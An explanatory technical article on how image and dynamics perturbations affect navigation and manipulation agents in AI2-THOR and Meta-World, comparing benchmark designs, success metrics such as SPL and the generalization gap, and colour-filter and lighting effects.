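# How visual and physical perturbations affect navigation and manipulation agents in AI2-THOR and Meta-World

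## The two simulators, their tasks and how success is measured

An embodied agent is a program that controls a real or simulated body and chooses its actions based on sensor input, usually camera images. Engineers train most embodied agents in simulation because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break. Training fits the agent to the simulation's specific conditions, such as its brightness, the height of the camera and the length of each step. If one of these conditions changes, the agent may fail at a task it used to complete, even in the same room with the same goal. Researchers call such a change a perturbation, a corruption or a domain shift.

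Much of the work on this problem uses AI2-THOR, a simulator where agents move through homes, or Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects on a table. Five studies supply most of the evidence. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) degrades the images and movements of navigation agents. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) varies a robot arm's surroundings in Factor World, its extension of Meta-World. The other three propose both tests and remedies. *Efficient Policy Adaptation with Contrastive Prompt Ensemble for Embodied Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents ConPE, a method for both simulators. *Learning Adaptive Cross-Embodiment Visuomotor Policy with Contrastive Prompt Orchestration* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPO for navigation, and *Factor-Aware Mixture-of-Experts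 with Pretrained Encoder for Combinatorial Generalization* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents FAME for the robot arm.

### AI2-THOR and its tasks

AI2-THOR comes from the Allen Institute for AI and runs in Unity, a video game engine. The agent's program sends a command such as "move ahead". Unity carries it out and returns a new camera image and facts about the scene, such as where each object is, whether a drawer is open and whether the last action worked. The agent normally gets only the image. According to *AI2-THOR* (2017), the simulator's paper, the full set of facts would make most tasks too easy, so researchers use it to compute rewards and build expert policies instead.

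Professional 3D artists built the two main scene sets by hand. iTHOR has 120 single rooms (kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms). RoboTHOR has 89 dorm-sized apartments with maze-like layouts. The institute built physical copies of many of them near its offices so that the same agent could run in both the simulated and the real version. Chattopadhyay and colleagues worked in RoboTHOR, and Choi and colleagues in iTHOR. New benchmarks still use the simulator, including Microsoft's *AsgardBench*, which tests whether agents revise household plans when the images contradict them. It starts each agent close to the objects, so it does not test navigation.

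Four tasks come up in the perturbation studies:

- PointNav (point-goal navigation): the agent gets the coordinates of a target and must go there. In RoboTHOR it also has a GPS and compass reading.
- ObjectNav (object-goal navigation): the agent gets the name of a category, such as "television" or "apple", and must find an instance of it. It has no GPS.
- Image-goal navigation: the agent gets a picture and must reach the place where its own view matches.
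- Room rearrangement: the agent gets images of the room as it is and as it should be, then moves objects until the two agree. This task needs extra commands such as "pick up cup".

In the usual setting, the agent can move ahead 0.25 m, turn left or right by 30 degrees, tilt its view up or down by 30 degrees (in ObjectNav), or end the episode. These movements are coarse, so the agent receives separate images rather than continuous video, and during training the view always shifts by about the same amount per action.

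The "end" action matters because it distinguishes an agent that recognises the target from one that wanders past it by luck. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommended counting an episode as a success only if the agent itself declares that it has arrived. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) kept this rule for ObjectNav and added that the agent must stand near the object, at a spot its body can occupy, with the object in view. An agent given perturbed images may therefore fail because it never gets near the target, or because it gets there and doesn't stop.

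### Meta-World

Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated Sawyer, a one-armed robot. MuJoCo, a physics engine, computes how the arm and the objects move. At every step, the policy outputs four numbers. Three set how far the hand should move along each spatial axis, and the fourth controls the gripper. *Meta-World* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, limits each number to between −1 and 1. In the reach task, the hand must reach a target point. In button-press, it must find and push a button, and in door-open, it must grasp a handle and swing the door open.

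The standard version of Meta-World gives the agent no camera images. Instead, the agent receives 39 numbers, which McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) list in *Meta-World+*. Eighteen describe the present moment (three for the hand's position, one for the gripper's opening, and seven for the position and orientation of each of two objects). Another eighteen give the same information for the previous step, and the last three describe the goal. Dim lighting cannot affect a policy that reads coordinates, so researchers who want to study visual perturbations must first give the agent images. Choi and colleagues used a first-person view, and Xie and colleagues used pictures of 84 by 84 pixels.

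In the standard Meta-World benchmark, objects and goals start in different places from episode to episode, but the table, background and camera stay the same. Xie and colleagues therefore added 11 adjustable factors. For FAME, Zhang and colleagues wrote a wrapper around the environment that changes object size, colour, lighting, friction and camera pose. Meta-World has no official perturbed version, and each team has built its own.

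The unperturbed Meta-World benchmark has also changed over time. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses the current v3 environments, while Choi and colleagues used v2. McLean and colleagues rebuilt the library in 2025 around Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, because the benchmark's reward functions had been replaced without documentation and papers were comparing results across the two sets. On one set of ten tasks, a method called PaCo succeeded 26.2% of the time with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones. This problem mostly doesn't affect the perturbation studies, because they train their Meta-World policies on demonstrations rather than rewards.

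### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and adjusts its policy so as to collect more of it. The reward that Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave their navigation agents is typical:

$$r_t = 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - \Delta_t - 0.01$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}$ is 1 when the agent ends the episode successfully and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta_t$ is the change in walking distance to the target since the last step. Moving closer makes $\Delta_t$ negative, which increases the reward. Each step also subtracts 0.01 from the reward to discourage unnecessary steps. The method needs about 75 million camera frames of training for PointNav and 300 million for ObjectNav.

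Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert. In Meta-World the expert is usually a short script that reads the exact positions of the objects and computes the right movement from them. Researchers record the script's actions along with the camera images, then train a network to predict the actions from the images. Xie and colleagues used this basic method, called behaviour cloning. Its weakness is that a small error can take the agent into a situation the expert never visited, where the next error is likely to be bigger. A perturbation at test time can start the same drift. Choi and colleagues used a variant called DAgger, in which the expert also supplies the right action for situations the learner reaches.

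Under either method, the policy needs an encoder, the part of the network that maps an image to a vector of numbers that it can use. Many teams use a pretrained one. CLIP, a popular choice, learned from a huge collection of web images and captions to give matching images and texts similar vectors. ConPE and CAPO build on CLIP, and FAME builds on DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. All three freeze the encoder, so policy training does not change its weights. The policy then needs less training because it does not have to use sparse rewards to learn how to interpret images.

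Zhang and colleagues motivate CAPO by pointing out that a frozen encoder processes every image in the same fixed way. If it assigns a dark kitchen a rather different vector from a bright one, a policy trained only in the bright kitchen must act on vectors that were not in its training data. ConPE and CAPO try to correct for this with visual prompts, short sequences of learned vectors that enter the encoder alongside the image and change what it extracts.

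### What a perturbation changes

The state $s$ is the full condition of the simulated world at one moment, including where the agent and the objects are and how they move. The observation function, $P(o \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent receives image $o$ in state $s$. The transition dynamics, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Both use probabilities to allow for noise. The agent never has access to $s$ itself. Each perturbation alters either the observation function or the transition dynamics or, in its practical effect, both.

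| What changes | Image received in a given state | Effect of an action |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | different | same |
| Blur, noise, dirt on the lens | different | same |
| Camera position, field of view | different | same |
| Wind, gravity, friction | same | different |
| Step size, turning angle | same, but other images follow each action | different |

The simplest perturbation is a change of colour, which leaves the physics unchanged, so the original sequence of actions would still succeed if the policy produced it. Wind and altered gravity don't change how any given scene looks, but they may keep the hand from reaching the position it was commanded to reach.

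Step size is harder to classify as a visual or physical perturbation. Strictly, it alters only the transition dynamics, since the view from a given spot stays the same. But when the step grows from 0.25 m to 0.5 m, the camera moves twice as far each time, so the agent also receives a sequence of images unlike any in training. This visual change probably affects a policy with a memory of past images, since such a policy probably relies on how far the camera moves between them.

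Chattopadhyay and colleagues explicitly separate the two rules, classing corruptions as either "visual" or "dynamics". Choi and colleagues don't make this distinction. Their formal definition of a domain mentions only what the agent observes, but the factors they vary include stride length, gravity and wind, so their results cover more than the "visual domains" they define.

Almost all of these perturbations are random draws or fixed settings, and none is chosen by searching for the change that harms performance most. The reported losses are therefore estimates for ordinary variation, and a deliberate attack could well cause larger ones.

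### Success rate and SPL

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent completes the task. The criteria for completion vary widely. Chattopadhyay and colleagues require a PointNav agent to stop within 0.2 m of the target, and an ObjectNav agent to stop within 1 m of the object with it in view. Both have 300 steps to do so. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), which tests agents that must find an object and answer a question about it, allows 1.5 m. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 m as typical for agents that follow spoken-style instructions. The survey also describes the oracle success rate, which counts an episode if the agent came close enough at any point. A large gap between the two rates means that the agent often gets close enough but fails to stop there.

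Meta-World returns a yes-or-no success flag. For the tasks in *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark built from Meta-World, success means that the object is within a task-specific distance of its goal. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts an episode as successful only if the condition holds at the last step, so an arm that reaches the goal and then drifts away has failed.

Success rates also depend on the rooms used for testing. Without any perturbation, the ObjectNav agents of Chattopadhyay and colleagues succeeded in 31% of episodes using ordinary colour images, compared with 99% for PointNav. Choi and colleagues report 89% on ObjectNav for an existing agent with a frozen CLIP encoder, tested in the conditions it had trained in. The first team tested in apartments that the agent had never visited, while the second used a single iTHOR room as its default, which probably explains much of the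 difference. A loss in percentage points is therefore hard to interpret without the starting success rate, because an agent that starts at 31% cannot lose 40 points.

Success rate ignores how the agent got there. For navigation, Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed SPL, success weighted by path length:

$$\text{SPL} = \text{mean}\left( S \cdot \frac{L_{\text{shortest}}}{\max(L_{\text{shortest}},\, L_{\text{taken}})} \right)$$

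The mean runs over all test episodes. For each episode, $S$ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, $L_{\text{shortest}}$ is the length of the shortest path from start to target, and $L_{\text{taken}}$ is the length of the agent's path. If the shortest path is 4 m and the agent succeeds after walking 5 m, the episode scores $1 \times 4/5 = 0.8$. If the agent walks the same 5 m but fails to declare its arrival, the episode scores 0.

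SPL is easier to interpret alongside the success rate. An agent that succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest route, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice the shortest distance. If SPL falls after a perturbation while the success rate holds steady, this suggests that the agent is taking longer routes. A fall in both means that more episodes are failing.

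Batra and colleagues list several flaws in SPL, two of which matter for perturbations. First, SPL counts only distance, so turning on the spot doesn't lower the score. In the expert demonstrations that Choi and colleagues collected, using turns of 5 degrees instead of 30 lengthened the average episode from 9.6 to 24.9 steps, but SPL barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.91. A study that reports only SPL could miss the extra steps entirely, at least until the agent reaches its step limit.

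The other flaw is that SPL is hard to compare between sets of scenes. A 1 m detour lowers the score to 0.8 on a 4 m route but only to 0.95 on a 19 m route, so equal drops in SPL in a small room and a large apartment do not necessarily mean equally bad navigation.

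## How test conditions are chosen, split and scored

The size of a reported loss depends on both the agent and the test. Researchers choose which conditions to change and by how much, which of those changes the agent may encounter during training, and how to combine thousands of episodes into one score. The five main studies differ in these choices, so a 20-point loss in one is not equivalent to a 20-point loss in another.

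### One change at a time

RobustNav, a benchmark by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, adds faults to the usual test of navigation in new places. Its agents train without faults in 60 RoboTHOR apartments and are tested in 15 others. The team sorted the 1,100 PointNav and 1,095 ObjectNav test episodes into easy, medium and hard by the length of the shortest path, which is at least 4.4 m in a hard PointNav episode.

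Seven of the faults affect the image. Four come from an earlier benchmark for image classifiers: spatter (dirt or water on the lens), motion blur, defocus blur and speckle noise. The other three are low light, a cracked lens and a field of view halved from 79 to 39.5 degrees. Other faults affect movement. The agent may move or turn by the wrong amount, drift to one side, or lose the ability to turn left or right. Some tests pair an image fault with a movement fault.

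Low light and the four borrowed faults each have five levels of severity, while the cracked lens and the narrow field of view have none. The main results use level 5, the most severe, and an appendix adds results for level 3.

RobustNav also allows an agent to adapt before its test. The agent may take up to about 166,000 steps in the faulty environment without reward, much as a newly delivered robot might practise in its owner's home. The team set this limit by checking roughly how many steps an agent needs to recover when it does get rewards. They also advise against training on the faults reserved for testing. If the training images include spatter, for example, a good score under spatter no longer shows that the agent can cope with an unfamiliar fault.

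Factor World also changes one thing at a time, but it tries many values of each factor. The 11 factors that Xie and colleagues added to Meta-World are:

- lighting and camera pose
- the textures of the objects, the table and the background
- the size, shape and starting position of the objects
- the position of the table and the starting pose of the arm
- distractor objects, which have nothing to do with the task.

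Their experiments measure the effect of seven of these. They left out object size and shape because it is hard to write a script that demonstrates the task with any object, and the arm's starting pose because an engineer can usually hold it constant. The object's starting position changes in every episode anyway.

In Factor World, a training environment is a combination of one value for each factor. The team trained policies on 5, 20, 50 or 100 environments. For the pick-place task, in which the arm moves a block to a goal, each dataset held 2,000 demonstrations, so policies trained on more environments got more variety from the same amount of data. To test a factor, the team drew 100 new values for it and left the rest of the training environments unchanged. They did this for three tasks, with five training runs for each.

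Test values differ more from training values for some factors than for others. The team split 162 texture images into 81 for training and 81 for testing, and 170 distractor objects into 100 and 70, so the test textures and objects are new to the policy. Light levels for training and testing come from the same range, so with 100 training environments, most new levels will lie between two training levels. A small drop in performance under new lighting therefore shows that the policy can interpolate, but not how well it would work in a much darker room.

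Simulation makes 100 values per factor practical. When the same team tested a real robot, they could try only two or three new settings for each factor. KitchenShift, an earlier simulated benchmark that they cite, has seven factors with fewer than ten settings each.

### The generalization gap

Xie and colleagues score each factor $F$ by its generalization gap:

$$\text{gap}_F = P_T - P_F$$

$P_T$ is the success rate in the training environments, and $P_F$ is the success rate after the change to factor $F$. If a policy succeeds in 90% of episodes in its training environments and in 60% with new table textures, the gap for table texture is 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

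The gap is useful for comparing factors, because every factor starts from the same $P_T$. It is less reliable for comparing policies, because a policy that fails at everything has a gap of zero, and a gap can shrink because $P_T$ fell rather than $P_F$ rose. This is a concern in Factor World, where some policies did slightly worse in their training environments as the number of those environments grew. Xie and colleagues therefore also report the success rates themselves, which rose in the changed environments, so the smaller gaps do reflect better policies.

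RobustNav calculates losses by a similar subtraction but from a different baseline. It measures the fault-free score in apartments the agent has never visited, so that score already includes the drop in performance from being somewhere new. Subtracting the score with the fault from this baseline gives the additional loss caused by the fault.

### Random mixtures of changes

In practice, several conditions often differ from training at once. Choi and colleagues tested ConPE on random combinations of such changes. In AI2-THOR, they generated 75 domains by varying the field of view, step length, turning angle, lighting and the angle by which the camera tilts. In their first-person version of Meta-World, they generated 70 by varying the camera position, gravity, wind and lighting.

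Each factor's value came from a uniform distribution, so every allowed value was equally likely. Brightness, for example, could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Turning angles came from a list of discrete values chosen to keep the task feasible.

The main tests divide the domains into groups:

- 4 source domains, in which the policy trains
- 30 seen target domains, which supply data for training the visual prompts but not the policy
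- 10 unseen target domains, which play no part in any training.

A target domain counts as "seen" if the prompts that steer the frozen encoder were trained on images recorded there by a scripted expert. The policy itself has never acted there, so a test in a seen domain is still zero-shot for the policy, and the drop from source to seen domains measures how it handles new conditions. In a separate set of tests on policies trained beforehand, Choi and colleagues use "unseen" more loosely, for 40 domains that were absent from policy training.

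For CAPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the division into 4, 30 and 10 domains but tested only ObjectNav. They count ten domain factors: brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, turning angle, tilt angle, step size and three bands of field of view. Their agents have up to 500 steps per episode, compared with 300 in RobustNav. If a change lengthens an episode to 400 steps, the agent could still succeed here but would fail in RobustNav.

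The CAPO team also reran ConPE, which succeeded in 83.3% of episodes in seen domains and 80.5% in unseen ones, compared with 83.3% and 79.7% in the original paper. The close match suggests that the two teams used very similar domains, so comparing their results is reasonable.

For FAME's tests, Zhang and colleagues chose nine Meta-World tasks and built five test environments for each. Each environment changes more factors than the one before, from one in the first to all five in the fifth. The score for a task is the average over the five environments at the end of training. The team repeated everything with three random seeds.

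The FAME paper is not entirely clear about which five factors these were. Its description of the environment lists object size, colour, lighting, friction and camera pose. A figure showing how FAME weights its factor-specific modules lists light strength, table texture, camera pose, arm pose and floor texture. Only lighting and camera pose clearly appear in both lists, so FAME's results are weak evidence about friction in particular.

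In FAME, the training data also overlaps with the tests more than in the other designs. The team recorded 50 demonstrations in the standard environment and 50 for each single factor, then made further recordings with two, three, four and all five factors changed. Training therefore already includes situations where all five factors change, even if the exact values differ from those in the tests. The results show how well a policy handles combinations of familiar factors, but not how it handles a factor that was never varied in training.

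| Test design | Conditions in the test | New to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| RobustNav | Image and movement faults, singly or in pairs | Apartments and faults |
| Factor World | 100 new values of one factor | The values of that factor |
| ConPE and CAPO | 30 seen and 10 unseen random mixtures | The mixtures, but not the room |
| FAME | Five environments with one to five changed factors | At most the exact values |

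### New conditions and new homes

Both ConPE and CAPO use a single iTHOR room, FloorPlan21, for training and testing. Their AI2-THOR results therefore apply only to changes in the lighting, the camera or the way the agent moves within that room. They don't show whether the agent would perform as well in other rooms.

RobustNav has the opposite limitation. It tests agents only in new apartments, so its results can't show how much a fault would matter in a familiar one. An agent might cope with blurred images in a familiar apartment because it has learned the layout, but get lost with the same blur in a new one. None of the five studies tested one agent in both familiar and new apartments, with and without the fault, which would be needed to measure this difference.

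The single room could bias the results in either direction. An agent that has learned one layout may look robust because it needs only a few visual cues, or fragile because it depends on the room's exact appearance. Either way, Zhang and colleagues can claim only that CAPO adapts to new conditions, and its 86% success rate in unseen domains does not measure its success in unseen homes.

The difference between scores in seen and unseen domains does not reliably measure the value of training the encoder or its prompts on similar images, because a large difference appears even when the encoder has learned from neither set of domains. EmbCLIP, a baseline in the ConPE study, uses a frozen CLIP encoder of this kind, and Choi and colleagues measured its ObjectNav success at 77.6% in the seen domains and 59.0% in the unseen ones. The CAPO team found almost the same difference for their own baseline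 with a frozen CLIP encoder, 77.7% against 59.8%.

These agents had no earlier exposure, so exposure can't explain the 18-point difference. The ten unseen domains are probably harder for ObjectNav, or further from the four source domains. In Meta-World's reach task, the same baseline did about equally well in both sets (64.7% and 66.7%), so the imbalance seems specific to some tasks. It is safest to compare methods within the same set of domains. ConPE beat EmbCLIP by 5.7 points in the seen domains and by 20.7 points in the unseen ones.

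### A harder task or a less robust policy

Some perturbations make a task harder for any policy. If a robot's steps shrink from 25 cm to 1 cm, even a perfect navigator needs far more of them and may run out of time. A fall in success can therefore come from the policy handling the perturbation badly or from the task itself becoming harder.

A scripted expert helps to separate losses caused by the policy from losses caused by a harder task. It doesn't use the camera, so changes in colour or lighting don't affect it. Suppose a learned policy's success rate falls from 90% to 50% in a new domain. If the expert still succeeds every time, the task is still possible, and the 40-point loss comes from the policy. If the expert's success rate falls from 100% to 60%, much of the policy's loss may come from the task itself.

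Choi and colleagues provide part of this information. For ten example domains in each simulator, they report the expert's average episode length and its SPL (in AI2-THOR) or reward (in Meta-World). Some domains take much more work than others: with 1 cm steps, the expert needed an average of 110 steps per episode instead of 9.6. But the tables don't include the learned policies' success rates in the same domains, so readers can't subtract one loss from the other.

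For FAME, Zhang and colleagues ran Meta-World's scripts under each change until they succeeded, and kept only the successful recordings. This is a sensible way to collect training data, but it discards the number of failed attempts, which would have shown which changes made the task harder.

An expert that reads the simulator's state is a poor reference when the camera itself loses information. If it opens a door in total darkness, that doesn't show that an agent with a camera could. An agent trained under the changed condition is a better reference. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained their PointNav agent further, with rewards, in the faulty environments. Under spatter its success rate rose from 33.6% to 91.8%, so the dirty images still held nearly all the information the agent needed. With the narrow field of view it rose only from 42.5% to 72.9%. Part of the remaining loss may be unavoidable,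 or the agent may have needed more than 166,000 training steps.

Neither reference gives a hard limit. An expert's success proves that the task is possible, but an expert may also fail at a task that a better script might complete. For example, a script written for the standard environment may fail in strong wind because its author never planned for wind.

### Averages and how far to trust them

Most of the scores are averages over domains, so one bad case changes them more when there are fewer domains. Total failure in one of ten unseen domains lowers the average by 10 points. The drop is 3.3 points for one of 30 seen domains and 1 point for one of Factor World's 100 values.

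Very different agents can also have the same average. An agent with 80% success over ten domains may succeed in 80% of episodes in each, or it may succeed every time in eight domains and never in the other two, which would make it useless in a home resembling either of those two. FAME's scores are particularly hard to interpret because they average over environments of increasing difficulty. A score of 20% could come from a policy that always succeeds with one changed factor and always fails with more.

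Reporting results by factor can reveal weaknesses that are not visible in an overall average. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues report ObjectNav success separately for ten groups of domains, each varying one factor. ConPE's success ranges from 67.0% to 97.0%. It has a higher overall average than EmbCLIP and does better in eight of the ten groups, but in the group where it reaches only 67.0%, EmbCLIP reaches 75.8%.

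*RoboStressBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input and which developers increasingly use in robots. It divides test conditions into material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, categories based on the physics of how a scene produces an image. It measures the effect of each on recognition, reasoning and planning separately. Different physical factors damaged different abilities, and overall accuracy often obscured this. The benchmark tests what a model can perceive and work out from images, so its results complement success rates in AI2-THOR or Meta-World but can't replace them.

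The studies also differ in how they repeat runs. ConPE averages 79.7% in the unseen ObjectNav domains, with a reported spread of 6.4 points over three seeds, so differences of a few points between methods there may be due to chance. RobustNav's appendix reports much smaller errors for its overall results, always below one point, but these come from running the test three times, apparently with the same trained agent. An error of 0.8 points is about what chance alone would produce over 3,300 episodes. It does not show whether a second agent, trained the same way from a different random start, would lose the same amount of performance.

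### Severity and the worst case

A single score also can't show how quickly an agent gets worse as a change grows. For that, a team needs to test the same policy at several strengths of the same change. Few of the designs allow this. RobustNav comes closest, with two levels for some faults, and even two levels reveal a difference that the main results conceal. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured the following PointNav success rates for agents that use colour images:

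| Fault | No fault | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 99.0% | 89.2% | 66.7% |
| Spatter | 99.0% | 38.4% | 34.6% |

Speckle noise does most of its damage between levels 3 and 5. Spatter does almost all of its damage by level 3, but there are no results for levels 1 and 2 to show where performance starts to collapse. Levels are also not comparable between faults because they describe how strongly a program alters the image, so level 3 can be mild for one fault and severe for another.

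In Factor World, Xie and colleagues shifted the camera and the 70 by 40 cm table by up to 2.5, 5 or 7.5 cm in most directions. The gap roughly doubled as the range widened. The training range widened along with the test range, so each point on the curve belongs to a different policy. The result shows that wider variation is harder to learn, but does not establish how far the camera can move before a given policy fails.

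Random draws are also a poor way to find the worst conditions. Suppose an agent fails badly in 5% of all possible domains. The chance that a test with ten random unseen domains includes none of these is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With 40 domains it is about 13%, and with 100 it is below 1%. Running more episodes in each domain does not reduce this chance.

A worst-case test would search for such conditions instead of relying on random draws to include them. A program would try some combinations of lighting, camera position and step size, measure the agent's success on each, and then try combinations similar to those where the agent did worst. RobustNav's level 5 doesn't search this way, because its settings are the same for every agent.

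The search would take a lot of computation, because every candidate setting needs enough episodes for a reliable success rate. It would also need limits on the settings and a reference for comparison, such as the scripted expert or an agent trained in the new condition. Otherwise it could select a pitch-dark room or a step too short to reach the target in time, where failure is little evidence about the policy's quality.

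## Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and image damage

A test can change the colours in an agent's images by applying a filter after the simulator renders each image, or by changing the lamps in the simulated room before rendering. Papers use words such as "brightness" and "illumination" for both methods, although they have different effects.

### Colour filters

An image stores three numbers for each pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* contains the usual formulas for changing them. It belongs to a popular software library that Xie and colleagues also used to vary the colours of their training images. If $p$ is one of a pixel's three numbers, the first three filters are:

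$$\text{brightness: } p' = b\,p \qquad \text{contrast: } p' = m + c\,(p - m) \qquad \text{saturation: } p' = g + s\,(p - g)$$

Here $m$ is the mean grey level of the whole image, and $g$ is the pixel's grey level, a weighted sum of its red, green and blue values ($0.2989R + 0.587G + 0.114B$). A factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged. Raising the contrast factor increases the difference between light and dark areas. Raising the saturation factor moves a pixel's red, green and blue values further from its grey level, which makes the colour stronger.

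The hue filter moves each pixel's colour around the colour wheel by a fraction $h$ of a full turn. An $h$ of 0 changes nothing, and an $h$ of 0.4 moves the colour by 144 degrees, which makes red things green.

The results still have to fit between 0 and 255, so the software clips them, replacing anything higher with 255 and anything lower with 0. The table below shows what each filter does to an orange-brown pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50. The settings come from the ConPE study, and the mean grey of 120 is an assumption.

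| Filter | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1.5 | (300, 150, 75) | (255, 150, 75) |
| Saturation 1.7 | (253, 83, −2) | (253, 83, 0) |
| Contrast 3.3 | (384, 54, −111) | (255, 54, 0) |
| Hue 0.4 | (50, 200, 160) | (50, 200, 160) |

Clipping pixel values at 255 destroys information. With a brightness factor of 1.5, every value from 170 upwards becomes 255. Dividing by 1.5 afterwards gives 170, so a red value that was originally 200 can't be recovered. If a white cup has a value of 240 and the pale table behind it has 180, both become 255 and the edge between them disappears.

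A contrast of 3.3 is much harsher. It clips pixel values of 83 or less to 0 and values of 161 or more to 255, so only 77 of the 256 levels remain distinct. Strong darkening also loses detail, even without clipping. A brightness of 0.1 reduces the 256 levels to 26 because the software stores pixel values as whole numbers.

The hue filter loses almost no information, since reversing the hue shift restores the original pixels apart from rounding errors. It can still cause failures if the policy relies on colour to recognise objects.

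Filters with the same name can use different formulas. Kornia, another image-processing library, has one saturation function that blends each pixel with its grey version and another that multiplies the pixel's saturation on the colour wheel. With a factor of 1.7, and saturation capped at its maximum, the second would turn the example pixel into (200, 67, 0) instead of (253, 83, 0).

### What the ConPE paper settles

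Choi and colleagues list the settings of ten example domains in each simulator. In AI2-THOR, one example has a contrast of 3.3, another has a saturation of 1.7 and a third has a hue of 0.4. The Meta-World examples include the same three values and a brightness of 1.5.

The brightness of 1.5 falls outside the range of 0 to 1 given in the paper's text, but that range may apply only to AI2-THOR. It appears in the description of AI2-THOR, where all ten examples have a brightness of 1.0, while the description of Meta-World gives no range. If brightness is a multiplier, a range of 0 to 1 means that the AI2-THOR agents saw normal and darker images but never brighter ones, and some of their domains could have been nearly black.

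The paper doesn't give the formulas or name a library. The unchanged examples have a brightness, contrast and saturation of 1 and a hue of 0, as they would with PyTorch's filters, so the team probably used filters of this type. The paper also omits the ranges for contrast, saturation and hue. Anyone recreating the domains exactly would have to find these details in the team's code.

The example domains confirm that the colour changes do not make the task harder, so any loss must come from the learned policy. In AI2-THOR, the scripted expert's average episode stayed at 9.58 steps with altered contrast or saturation and was 9.50 steps with altered hue. In Meta-World, the expert's episodes stayed at 48 steps under all four colour changes.

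The size of that loss is unclear. Choi and colleagues report results for each of the ten factors but identify only one, camera position, so readers can't tell which results are for colour.

### Changing the lamps

AI2-THOR can also change the light itself. *Domain Randomization*, a page of the simulator's documentation, describes a command that multiplies each lamp's intensity by a random factor, between 0.5 and 1.5 in the example. The command can also give the lamps random colours. It can change all the lamps together or each one independently.

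Independent changes produce images that no brightness filter could. Suppose a ceiling lamp adds 60 to the brightness of a tabletop and a desk lamp adds 40. A spot in the desk lamp's shadow gets only the 60 from the ceiling, so it is 60% as bright as the table around it. If the ceiling lamp drops to half its strength, the table falls to 70 and the shadow to 30, or 43% as bright. A filter that darkened the whole image would have kept the ratio at 60%. (Real rendering is more complicated, but light from several lamps does add up in this way.)

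Coloured lamps also differ from a hue filter. A red lamp makes a white wall look red, but a hue filter leaves it white because white and grey pixels have no hue to shift.

AI2-THOR's lighting command changes the strength and colour of the lamps but not their positions, so shadows become lighter or darker without moving. Moving a lamp would shift the shadows and the highlights on shiny objects, putting edges where the agent has never seen them. Other commands give objects new materials or random colours. They change each object separately, whereas a hue filter shifts every hue in the image by the same angle.

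Factor World also changes the light in the scene. Xie and colleagues draw two numbers between 0.2 and 0.8, one for ambient light, which reaches every surface equally, and one for diffuse light, which is strongest on surfaces that face the lamp. In the standard model of shading, a surface's brightness is proportional to

$$a + d\cos\theta$$

where $a$ is the ambient light, $d$ is the diffuse light and $\theta$ is the angle between the lamp's direction and the direction the surface faces. With $a = 0.2$ and $d = 0.8$, the side of a block that faces the lamp is five times as bright as a side that gets no direct light. With $a = 0.8$ and $d = 0.2$, it is only 1.25 times as bright. The brightest side looks the same in both cases, but the block looks solid in the first and almost flat in the second.

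Lighting was among the easier factors for the simulated policies. Xie and colleagues also tested their real robot under bright LED lamps with coloured filters, which tinted the scene and cast new shadows. Success fell from 91.7% to 83.3%, but each new setting had only 12 trials, so the drop could be due to chance. The robot's policy had trained on images with random colour changes, and success might fall further without that training.

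### Damaged images in RobustNav

Most of RobustNav's image faults imitate a bad camera rather than a change in the room. Motion blur imitates a shaking robot, defocus blur an out-of-focus lens, and speckle noise a grainy sensor. Speckle noise is proportional to a pixel's brightness, so at a noise level of 20%, a pixel value of 200 typically changes by about 40 and a value of 20 by about 4. The cracked lens has a fixed pattern for each of the 15 test apartments.

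These effects are simplified. When a real camera moves sideways, nearby objects blur more than distant ones, but a standard blur filter blurs the whole image equally. None of the faults specifically changes hue or saturation, so RobustNav provides little evidence about either.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested one set of agents with colour images only and another with an added depth sensor, which measures the distance to each point in the view. The faults damaged the colour images but not the depth readings. The table gives success rates at the highest severity. These differ slightly from the earlier severity results, which are averages over three test runs.

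| Fault | PointNav, colour | PointNav, colour and depth | ObjectNav, colour | ObjectNav, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | 31.1% | 35.6% |
| Motion blur | 95.7% | 99.4% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% | 95.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |
| Defocus blur | 75.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
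| Spatter | 33.6% | 98.9% | 6.8% | 21.1% |

In PointNav with colour images, low light lowers success by 4 points and spatter lowers it by 65. In ObjectNav, every fault cuts the agent's successes by about two-thirds or more. The difference probably comes from what each agent needs the camera for. A PointNav agent has GPS and a compass, so it needs images mainly to get around walls and furniture. An ObjectNav agent also has to recognise the target, and an apple is harder to recognise than a wall in a dark image.

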